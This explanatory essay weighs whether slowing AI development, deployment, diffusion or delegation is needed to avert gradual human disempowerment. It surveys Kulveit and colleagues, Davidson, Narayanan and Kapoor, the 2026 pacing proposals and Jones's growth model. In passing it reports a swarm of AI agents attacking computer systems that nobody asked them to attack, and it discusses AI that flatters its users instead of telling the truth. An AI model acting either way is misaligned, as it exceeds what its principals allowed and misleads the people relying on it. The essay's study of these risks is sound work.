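# Does averting gradual human disempowerment require slowing AI diffusion and deployment?

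## What gradual disempowerment is, and whether its authors want AI slowed

Gradual disempowerment is the possibility that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, because artificial intelligence (AI) replaces them in the work and decisions that keep those systems running. This could happen without an AI system revolting or anyone seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the idea and gave its fullest statement in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which they published in January and presented later that year at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Most earlier research on catastrophic risk from AI concerned deliberate misuse, such as the design of bioweapons, or a powerful system that abruptly turns on the people who run it.

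Slowing AI seems an obvious remedy for a danger that builds up through many small replacements of people by AI. "Slowing AI" can refer to at least four processes, and a law can slow any one of them without restricting the others. Development is the building of more capable systems, such as when a company spends months training its next model. Deployment is the release of a system for use, such as when the company opens the finished model to paying customers. Diffusion is the spread of AI use through firms, governments and daily life, such as when one law firm after another starts drafting contracts with the model, and it can trail deployment by years. Delegation means letting AI make decisions that people used to make. A manufacturer whose buyers ask a model to compare suppliers is using AI for advice, but if it lets the model choose the supplier and place the order, it has delegated the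 decision.

### The argument

Kulveit and colleagues first ask why large institutions serve people at all. Markets, governments and cultures broadly deliver what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will. People keep them doing so partly through explicit means, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly implicitly, because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit dependence matters more than the explicit means, and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

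The economy depends on people as consumers and workers. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US gross domestic product (GDP), and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Shops sell coffee to ordinary people because those people have money, which most of them earn by working. States need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gives even autocrats a reason to fund schools and to avoid provoking the police and the army, whose members can refuse orders. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, and the authors cite them as a partial precedent. Culture has also depended on people, because ideas and customs have spread only through human minds. A custom that ruined its community therefore tended to disappear with it.

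*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition will push people to hand work and decisions to AI. Earlier machines took over only narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but a person still had to know what to calculate. AI may take over both. A company that insists on close human oversight will fall behind rivals that let AI decide faster and more cheaply. Human experts need years of training, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employing people also involves minimum wages, safety rules and social contributions, while AI systems have few equivalent costs. Firms and students can speed up the change by no longer investing in skills they expect AI to have soon. Governments face similar pressure from military rivals and from the cost of their own bureaucracies. In private life the pressure is gentler and comes from AI companions, which offer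 unlimited patience and affection that other people do not.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems can't be relied on to check one another, for example by voters using the state to protect workers, because the powerful decide which system influences which. For decades the tobacco industry used its profits to shape both law and public attitudes. They add that fixing a problem in one system can create a weakness in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income, people can still buy food, but they now depend on a government that no longer depends on their work. The same incentives to replace people also act on all the systems at once, so no sound system is left to fix the others.

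Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay as well off as before or grow richer, but their share of resources and decisions shrinks. The paper compares this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose communities are marginalized within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues regard even relative disempowerment as an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct its resources toward its own goals.

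Relative disempowerment would also be hard to notice. In the paper's simplified model, adapted from work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first as AI spreads, then collapse before the last tasks are automated, so a government that waited for wages to fall would be acting late.

The argument is theoretical, supported by historical parallels and economic reasoning about incentives. It depends on AI becoming a better or cheaper substitute for people across most work, including governing. *Gradual Disempowerment* does not claim to have measured any disempowerment so far, and it puts the lack of ways to measure it first among the problems to fix.

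### What the authors propose, and what it would slow

Kulveit and colleagues sort the possible remedies into four kinds. The first is measurement. They want statisticians to track AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, and the amount of money AI spends unsupervised. For culture, they suggest measuring how much widely consumed content people still create, and for politics, how complex legislation is, as a rough sign of whether citizens can still follow it. Tracking these figures would not by itself slow AI, although a legislature could tie limits to them.

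The paper's next set of measures would limit AI's influence, and these would slow its deployment. They include rules requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI autonomy in particular domains, and restrictions on AI owning assets or taking part in markets. The paper also lists cultural norms against AI that is too autonomous and progressive taxes on AI-generated revenue, with the proceeds going to citizens and to subsidies for human participation in key sectors.

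These measures would mostly slow delegation, and only in some places. A rule that a human judge must decide every sentence would keep AI from deciding, but the judge's clerks could still use it for research. A ban on ownership by AI would close one route by which AI could gain control of resources. The tax would make AI labour more expensive relative to human labour, so firms would switch later or less completely. It might also slow development a little by lowering the return on new models. None of these measures would stop a company from training a more capable system.

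To strengthen human influence, the paper calls for faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting, AI delegates that argue for a person's interests at the speed of the systems around them, and a requirement that AI systems or their outputs be understandable to people. Only the last of these could slow deployment, and the AI delegates would increase the use of AI in public life.

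The last kind of remedy is system-wide alignment. An AI system is usually called aligned when it reliably does what its developer or user intends. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that aligning systems one at a time would be enough, and they want research into how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving human ends. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment".

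*Gradual Disempowerment* also acknowledges the drawbacks of limiting AI. Limits sacrifice some of AI's benefits, and the more they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get around them. A bank could satisfy an oversight rule by employing someone to approve whatever the model recommends. Limits also work badly if only some countries adopt them, since those countries may fall behind, leaving the largest economies in the states whose people have lost the most influence. The paper concludes that such limits "will likely serve mostly as stopgaps" that help in reaching a more durable solution. It does call for slowing in the narrow sense of holding back delegation to AI in important domains, but not for halting or slowing AI development.

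### Krueger and Duvenaud

David Krueger, one of the six authors and an assistant professor at the University of Montreal, was arguing by April 2026 that the world should stop AI at once. He founded Evitable, a nonprofit that he introduced in *AI is not inevitable* as a bet that society will reject AI. According to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he has called for "enforceable, international limits on AI capabilities", which governments would enforce, and suggested that the most robust way to end the AI race is to stop producing advanced AI chips.

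Krueger argues that nobody knows which level of capability is dangerous and that progress could jump suddenly, so clear signs of danger might come too late. Stopping also takes time, because the United States would have to decide to do it, reach an agreement with China and perhaps a few other powers, and then bring in the rest of the world. He objects to a pause by the United States alone because it would gain only a few months or at best a few years, depending on how far behind China is, how hard it is racing and how much its progress relies on copying American companies. The race would then resume, quite possibly with the problem still unsolved.

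Most of this case concerns machines that outwit people, and it would hold even if gradual disempowerment were no danger. But Krueger does draw on the 2025 argument when he claims that stopping gets harder every day, because AI companies grow richer and AI becomes more deeply embedded in society and its infrastructure.

David Duvenaud, a co-author at the University of Toronto, puts better forecasting, institutions and means of coordination ahead of slowing AI. He also warns against taking costly action on his word alone. Although he thinks the outcome could be catastrophic, his caution fits the evidence. If nobody can yet say which kinds of delegation do lasting harm, a costly ban may well target the wrong ones. His priorities still allow for slowing AI later, since any international limit would need the coordination he wants to build.

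### The case for slowing

The 2025 paper contains the premises for a stronger case for slowing AI than its authors make. Human influence rests partly on institutions' need for people, and delegation to AI removes that need, so another safeguard has to replace it. Safeguards take time to build, delegation is hard to reverse, and competition will drive firms and states to delegate before the safeguards are ready. On this argument, people will lose influence they cannot win back unless someone slows delegation.

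The claim that safeguards take time is the best supported. Kulveit and colleagues point out that societies needed decades of painful experience to learn about spam, online radicalisation and addictive social media, and that AI will bring subtler versions of all three. Nobody has even designed the institutions that would keep people influential once their labour is not needed. But nobody knows how long developing them would take, so a five-year delay might be more than enough or might achieve nothing.

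The argument depends more on irreversibility, which has less support. If delegation were easy to undo, a country could try it, watch the results and pull back. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect that it will be hard to undo: human skills decay, firms that return to human staff lose to those that don't, companies that grow rich on AI can pay for lobbying, and workers nobody needs can't strike effectively. These reasons are persuasive for an economy in which AI does nearly everything, but much weaker for the early stages, when a firm that regrets automating its customer service can hire people again. The tobacco industry held off regulation for decades, but many governments then restricted smoking, at a time when voters and workers still had leverage. There may be a point beyond which that kind of correction fails, and Kulveit and colleagues list the search for such thresholds among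 the open research questions.

Competition creates real pressure to let AI make decisions wherever it decides better or more cheaply and the law allows it. But this complicates the argument for slowing AI, because the same pressure makes it dangerous to wait and difficult to slow down.

Even if all of these claims are true, they do not quite show that AI must be slowed. They require that adequate institutional safeguards be in place before delegation reaches harmful levels, which depends on how fast each develops. If, for illustration, harmful levels of delegation are six years away and adequate safeguards are ten, delaying delegation by four years would close the gap. Building the safeguards in six years instead of ten would also close it, as would gaining two years on each side. Someone who accepts every premise could therefore put all their effort into faster institutional reform, which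 is close to what Duvenaud recommends.

The value of that alternative depends on how much reform can be sped up. Elections, court rulings and changes of habit are hard to speed up, and the legislatures that would carry out the reform face the same pressures as everyone else. Some of the missing pieces are research problems that more effort may not solve sooner. These limits give slowing AI some value as insurance but don't make it strictly necessary.

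The premises also concern delegation, whereas Krueger wants to stop development. A more capable model displaces nobody until someone puts it to work. The best argument for moving from one position to the other is that limits on development may be easier to enforce. Delegation happens inside millions of offices, where a human signature may not show that a human made the decision, while the most advanced AI depends on specialised chips, which inspectors could more plausibly count. If limits on delegation fail as badly as Kulveit and colleagues fear, governments may have to restrict development. That would prevent some beneficial uses of AI that threaten no one's influence, and it would not limit the delegation that existing models already allow.

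Pausing AI development, rather than limiting deployment, is still difficult to do alone. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has said that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in Downes 2026, a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*). *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland 2026) makes a similar point about countries. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks that making superintelligent AI safe would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. He proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, using the pause to seek a deal with China, and resuming as slowly as the competition permits if the talks fail. Under this plan, a pause by one country is useful even if it is temporary. If safeguards against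 gradual disempowerment also take many years, the American lead would be too short for them as well.

### The slowdown proposals of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies also called for limits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly (Amodei 2026). He argued this because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His plan has three steps, and training would continue throughout. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then seek coordination with authoritarian ones.

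Amodei's plan would hold back improvements in capability until safety work catches up, but it does not limit how widely firms use the models they already have, or for what. The dangers he names at the outset are loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. Economic disruption overlaps with gradual disempowerment but is not the same, since people can lose influence in an economy that is running smoothly. He does write that society must have a say in how AI is used, and that pacing development would give it more time to deliberate.

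Amodei also explains why he saw little value in the pause that others proposed in 2023. The question then, he writes, was "what would you do with the extra time?", and models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He now thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. That estimate is about technical work on AI models, though, and a year or two is a short time to reform tax systems, courts and elections.

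In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlines legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds ever better AI without human involvement. He also calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic, acting on its own, put off the start of its next major training run by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, finds the company's idea of good practice badly inadequate for superintelligence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, "leaving the economic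 and social impacts", which is where gradual disempowerment would begin.

The same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published a proposal whose language comes closer. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* opens with the belief that AI should "maximize human empowerment", and gives this as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and human abilities grow, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The proposal suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, calls the plan a fancy way of saying that there are no limits (Downes 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*).

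Altman and Brockman, quoted in Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), concede that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Their concern is AI far cleverer than people. The loss of control that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires only AI that is good enough and cheap enough to replace people. A limit set well above human ability would leave companies and governments free to use such AI as widely as they liked.

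## Two arguments that no deliberate slowdown is needed: aligned AI and naturally slow adoption

The case for slowing delegation assumes that people would lose influence even to aligned AI, and that AI will spread faster than institutions can adapt. Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups could use AI to seize power, rejects the first assumption. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject the second.

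### Whether aligned AI would be enough

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the 2025 paper, Davidson accepts that AI may one day do almost all the work and make almost all the decisions, but he doubts that this would leave everyone powerless. He argues that once human wages disappear, the money firms now spend on workers would go to the owners of capital, who are people. AI systems might earn wages, but companies can copy them so quickly that competition would push those wages down towards the cost of the computers they run on, leaving the systems little to save. If they did earn more, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the revenue to citizens. People would not need to manage their wealth well, because aligned AI could invest it for them.

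Kulveit replied below the notes that shares and tax revenue benefit people only while a state enforces their claim to them, so people would depend on the state more than before. Davidson asked why that dependence would grow, since everyone already depends on the state. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, whereas a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

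In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud draws a parallel with the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections when the Industrial Revolution began but mostly missed out on the new wealth. The example shows how owners can be left behind in a growing economy. It doesn't show humans losing ownership altogether, because the new wealth went to other people.

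Davidson also expects people with money to keep control of culture, because they choose what to watch and buy. He expects those who fall for manipulative content to do visibly badly, and others to avoid copying them. Kulveit objects that culture shapes what consumers want. He points to anonymous accounts in India and Pakistan whose owners have little money but influence political argument in the United States. The correction Davidson expects works best when people can see the harm. An addiction that ruins someone within a year puts others off, but a growing belief that AI should make all the important decisions would not look harmful to the people who held it.

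Davidson argues that leaders with truthful AI advisers would learn in time that they were about to lose power. Only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. They would deal with one another repeatedly, so each could punish a partner who broke an agreement, which makes cooperation easier to sustain.

Duvenaud calls such advice the biggest reason for hope, but he doesn't think it is enough, because people can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it. He cites the world wars, since attempts to avoid a conflict can feed it, and companies that grow more bureaucratic even though their staff can see it happening. He also doubts that states will let citizens have AI that is fully loyal to them, since it could help them organise a very effective protest, or a coup. Governments would keep obedient systems for themselves and leave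 everyone else with "hobbled civilian versions". That would be bad for citizens, but it is no reason to think that the leaders themselves would lose power.

Davidson gives some of the better reasons to doubt that leaders could coordinate. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs, and hundreds of executives and officials who would all have to agree. A country's AI could not verify a rival's system without inspecting its code and training data, and the rival would refuse for fear of spying. Companies might also stop selling truthful AI because customers and governments prefer to be flattered. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected but still thinks it unlikely, partly because AI has to be truthful wherever users can check its answers, and that honesty may well carry over to answers they can't check.

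Davidson's argument about timing bears most directly on slowing AI. A coup or an AI takeover might be over before anyone could respond, but people can study a gradual problem as it unfolds, with powerful AI to help, so he would leave most of the work until later. Kulveit (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, had already answered a similar suggestion, arguing that by the time superintelligent AI exists, weaker AI will have spread through the institutions that build it and made people less important there. Duvenaud describes a race between declining human influence and improving coordination, and he doesn't know which will happen first. Waiting is safe only if people can still reverse course when the damage becomes clear, and neither side has evidence that they could.

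Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives a reason to doubt gradual disempowerment that relies on neither aligned AI nor slow adoption. He objects that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show societies drifting towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People interpret what is happening to them, organise and fight back, so the path could branch or reverse. This is a poor argument against slowing AI, since an organised opposition would demand restrictions on AI, among other things. Jedlička does not find the prospect reassuring either. He expects major social conflict and lists lock-in among the mechanisms at work.

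### Whom aligned AI would serve

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as solving alignment. Kulveit thinks AI could gradually disempower people even if it does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants without gross errors. He accepts that the danger would go away if AI did what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, but that is a far more demanding standard. Davidson says that even if AI met only the weaker standard, he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about AI that seeks power.

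Kulveit questions whose instructions the AI would follow. He argues that companies and governments will build the most capable systems, which will serve those institutions rather than any particular person. If the US government's AI were loyal to the state in general, he says, officials would end up approving whatever it decided. If it were loyal to the president, the republic would become a personal dictatorship. Davidson answers that officials would foresee the first outcome and change the AI's goals. He also asks why AI loyal to the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people.

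The two sides also read the history of the British monarchy differently. Kulveit notes that tax officials still collect revenue in the king's name although he has little say in how the state uses it, which shows how formal power can become empty. A reader objected that kings did not lose power quietly. Charles I defied Parliament and was executed, and his successors gave way partly because they feared the same fate. This counts against the idea that humans would lose power without noticing, although the kings did notice and still lost theirs.

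Kulveit compares replies of this kind to a shell game. When he argues that people will lose their wages, critics answer that the state will redistribute income. When he argues that the state will depend less on its citizens, they answer that culture and democracy will restrain it, and when he raises culture, they return to the economy or the government. Each answer is reasonable, but all three systems would depend less on people at the same time. Davidson replies that the connections between these systems could equally work in people's favour. People control all three today, so their wealth and political influence could protect each other. Both accounts are coherent, and which one comes true may depend on whether people secure their claims to income before they lose the ability to strike or withhold taxes.

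### Everyone, or only most people

After a couple of days' thought, Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This is a relative estimate, so if someone put each of the other two dangers at 20%, it would imply a 2% chance of this one, which is not negligible for a permanent loss. One of the paper's authors similarly objected that the relevant test is whether the danger is plausible enough to deserve attention, and Davidson softened his wording in response.

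Davidson concedes that most people could still lose power. He thinks AI will tend to concentrate wealth in the small fraction of people who own substantial capital, and that states will have less reason to look after citizens whose work they don't need. Business owners and officials could end up with nearly all the power without plotting to seize it, just by letting competition continue. For most people, the result would be much the same as the one Kulveit and colleagues describe. Davidson's argument is therefore mainly about whether the few who still held power would also lose it, and it gives little reason to think everyone else would keep theirs.

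As a remedy, he suggests that governments could give everyone money from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the yearly return, so that people would have their own income without annual redistribution. This doesn't require a slowdown, but a legislature would have to act while voters still have leverage, and a slowdown could give it more time to do so.

Davidson thinks that slowing is unnecessary, and that once there is strong evidence that AI is deeply aligned, keeping people in their roles would do harm, because people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent. He compares it to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. On this view, a rule that reserves judgments or budgets for people would cause deaths, waste money and protect nothing of value. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the ability to decide is part of what people stand to lose. Davidson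 cares more about whether decisions are good for people, or what people would have wanted, than about who makes them. This disagreement is about values, so progress in alignment research won't settle it.

Davidson's objection also applies only after alignment has been achieved. He says he is much more sympathetic to the 2025 argument if AI is not aligned, because competition would then push people to rely on AI that doesn't represent them. Someone who agrees with Davidson's reasoning could still want to slow development until there is evidence that AI is aligned.

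### Adoption as a natural brake

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which were transformative but took decades to change the economy. They distinguish four stages: the invention of new AI methods, innovation that turns those methods into products, decisions to adopt the products, and diffusion through the economy. Each stage has its own limits on how fast it can proceed, so a sudden improvement in models need not change people's lives quickly.

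Narayanan's main example in his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?* is the electric factory. Owners first replaced the central steam engine with an electric generator and gained little. The large gains came when they used the new portable power to rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line, which also required new training, hiring practices and labour laws. That took 40 years. He expects AI to need similar reorganisation and says it has barely begun, even in software engineering.

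Safety also limits how fast AI is adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, such as assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still used decades-old statistical techniques, partly because complex models are hard to test for every situation. More recently, Narayanan's team found that the accuracy of AI agents had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks is useful if it always succeeds on the same ones, because a firm can give it only those tasks. If it fails unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, someone has to check all its work.

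Narayanan and Kapoor note that regulators enforce many of these limits, for example when the US Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices. Regulators can also loosen them. Suppose a state let an AI system prescribe a few low-risk medicines. At first, a doctor would have to approve every prescription. Later, doctors would review prescriptions after they were issued, and eventually they would check only a sample.

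Such a sequence would move from AI that makes recommendations to AI that makes decisions, with a doctor reviewing some of the results. If the state ended each stage after a set number of patients rather than years, a popular service could pass through all of them within weeks. The state could tighten the rules again if something went wrong, but the limit would exist only because regulators had set it, and they would have planned from the start to relax it. Some of the slowness that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on is therefore deliberate, and it would shrink if governments decided that licensing and safety rules were holding AI back.

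### Average firms and powerful ones

The figures for the whole economy mostly fit their prediction. A quarter of US business establishments use AI, according to Census Bureau data reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share is above 60% in computing and publishing, and growth in use has slowed among establishments with fewer than ten employees. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a study by Gallup and two partners in which 28% of US employees say they use AI at least weekly. The benefits are even more uneven. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of adults across the country, found that 9% of workers account for more than half of the hours AI saves.

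These surveys measure use rather than delegation, so a bakery that asks a chatbot to tidy up its emails counts the same as a lender that lets AI approve loans. Much of the use does look like assistance. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users say they spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort. But adoption is running 2.3 percentage points ahead of what firms predicted six months earlier, and it may not stay smooth. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs's finding that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns, so several years with few layoffs could be followed by a year with many.

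AI companies have fewer reasons to delay using AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, notes that these companies face little regulation, are skilled at using AI and already work with their own latest models. It quotes Altman as saying that its use for faster AI research may be the most significant thing about advanced AI. How much control this takes from people depends on the task. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's job, and that the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. A company can therefore automate nearly all its coding and still leave people in charge. Leading research is closer to making decisions, but an August 2026 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, listed in their *At a glance*, concludes from early evidence in two case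 studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

The AI Futures Project argues more generally that the most aggressive adopters set the pace. It considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the organisations that matter most, and cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. It adds that individuals can bypass a cautious institution, citing a study from about 2024 in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, regardless of whether their hospitals had approved it.

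Whether average or elite adoption matters more depends on the source of human influence. People's bargaining power as workers and taxpayers depends on the whole economy, so slow adoption by ordinary firms protects it. A government's need for loyal officials and soldiers depends on a few large organisations. If the army and the tax authority automated early, the government could become less dependent on its citizens even while the national average stayed low because most shops and factories had hardly changed. Early adoption by AI companies also matters, because faster research there would bring forward the systems that everyone else will later adopt.

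Even where diffusion is slow, it postpones gradual disempowerment without preventing it. If it delays harmful levels of delegation until adequate safeguards are ready, it provides as much time as a deliberate slowdown would have. But somebody still has to build the safeguards, and politicians have little reason to hurry when change is slow. Narayanan also says the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as from self-improving AI, although he doubts that a single laboratory breakthrough could put everyone out of work.

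Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep control because human jobs will increasingly consist of directing and checking AI, much as a crane operator directs a machine that does the lifting. Narayanan does not think this will happen by itself. He warns that people gradually give up control when they treat AI agents as black boxes, and he calls a future in which AI owns and runs companies dystopian, whether or not the AI is aligned. He says preventing that future will take policy and politics. Davidson would welcome much of this delegation to AI if the AI were aligned, so the two main arguments against a slowdown lead to nearly opposite policies.

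Narayanan and Kapoor oppose drastic restrictions on AI companies and prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal democratic procedure. They admit that governments have so far invested too little in resilience. Their examples are cyberattacks and biological weapons, which involve an attacker to defend against, as gradual disempowerment does not. But their test leaves room for some limits on delegation. A law requiring a human judge to decide every criminal sentence would restrict activity before harm was demonstrated, but a legislature could pass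 it through normal procedure, and it would bind the courts that might otherwise delegate sentencing, not the company that built the model.

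## What delay would cost: accelerationists and growth economists

Even a slowdown that proved unnecessary might be worthwhile as insurance if it did little harm. Accelerationists, who want companies to build and deploy AI as fast as possible, argue that it would do great harm because people whom AI could have cured would die waiting. Economists and philosophers have modeled the trade-off between AI's benefits and its dangers, and their results depend heavily on how much they value extra wealth and extra years of life.

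### Lives lost and the claim of inevitability

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the American technology investor Marc Andreessen wrote, "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," and called deaths that a blocked AI would have prevented "a form of murder". Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes a milder passage, in which he says that AI can save lives "if we let it" and that medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together. A critical commentary in Fortune (2023) asks whether anyone seriously wants to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen would say about the lives AI might end. Some proposals would slow medical AI. Krueger's call to stop development, for example, does not target medicine but would hold back the more capable systems that medical researchers might use.

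In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) add that resisting automation is futile. According to Fortune, the three worked at the research nonprofit Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate whole jobs. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives largely fix the order in which societies invent things. For example, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil say governments can restrain a technology that has good substitutes, such as nuclear power, but have failed to restrain technologies with large and unique advantages, such as nuclear weapons. They argue that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that only assists them, because a cleaner with a better vacuum can still clean only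 one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms.

The founders also welcome this outcome. They expect full automation to bring cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, and perhaps an end to chronic pain, so they would rather hasten it than delay it. They don't discuss what would keep governments responsive to people whose work nobody needs. They also concede that a society may be able to delay or regulate a technology it can't forgo. The case for slowing AI requires only that such delay is possible and that people use the extra time to build safeguards. Trying to accelerate automation also assumes that its timing can change.

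Erdil has since joined Google DeepMind. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast episode from 27 November, he gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. He sees at most about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through runaway improvement of its own software. He thinks it is too early to pause, but this is an objection to timing, so he could support a pause later. According to Patel's summary, he and his fellow guest Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence much sooner, agree that civilisation needs a workable plan. If full automation is 14 years away, most of the benefits the Mechanize essay describes are also distant, and institutions have longer to prepare.

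### Whether people should mind losing power

A reader who commented on *Gradual Disempowerment* questioned whether a peaceful loss of relative power would be bad. Like Duvenaud, this reader cited the aristocracy in the Industrial Revolution, but noted that aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off and that most other people gained. AI systems might likewise grow more powerful than humans while trading with them in ways that benefit both. They might also have interests that matter morally, in which case a flourishing AI civilisation could be a good outcome, much as parents are glad when their children grow up and pursue their own goals.

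Another commenter asked what humans could offer in trade once machines did almost everything better. The answer was that they could offer their property, which the law would protect as it protects pensioners' savings. Kulveit's reply to Davidson applies here, because such protection lasts only while a state enforces it. The same commenter also pointed out that if AI systems earned higher returns on capital than humans, they might end up owning all the capital.

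The moral argument is stronger than the economic one. If AI systems can have experiences, their welfare counts, and a ban on AI ownership or a long delay would cause a loss that no estimate of human benefits includes. But nobody has established that they can. If they can't, humans would have handed over control of the future for nothing and might be unable to take it back. People who favor handing over control therefore have a reason to wait for better evidence about AI minds.

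### Jones's model of growth and extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, treats the choice as a gamble. In the simple model in Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises economic growth to a rate g but carries a hazard rate δ, here the chance per year that it kills everyone. If society uses AI for T years, consumption per person grows from c₀ to c₀·exp(gT), and the chance of survival is exp(−δT). Jones sets the value of being dead at zero and looks for the T that maximises expected welfare:

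exp(−δT) · u(c₀·exp(gT))

Here u(c) is the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from consumption c. Using AI for slightly longer loses δ·u(c), because everyone might die, and gains g·c·u′(c), because the survivors grow richer. Society should stop when the two are equal, which gives the rule

u(c) / (u′(c)·c) = g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts annual consumption per person at about $40,000, so the left side is roughly six. If AI raises growth to 10% a year and carries a 1% annual risk, the right side is ten. In that case, society should use AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

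How long that takes depends on how quickly people tire of extra wealth, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. A coefficient of 1 gives logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Higher coefficients mean that each doubling adds less than the one before. With a 1% annual risk, Jones obtains these results:

| Risk aversion | Years of use | Final consumption | Chance of extinction |
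|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The first two rows can be checked by hand. With logarithmic utility and today's consumption set at 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + log c. It reaches ten when log c = 4, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. The chance of surviving those 40 years is exp(−0.4), or about 67%. With risk aversion of 2, the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. It reaches ten when c = 11/7, after about four and a half years, and the chance of surviving that long is about 96%.

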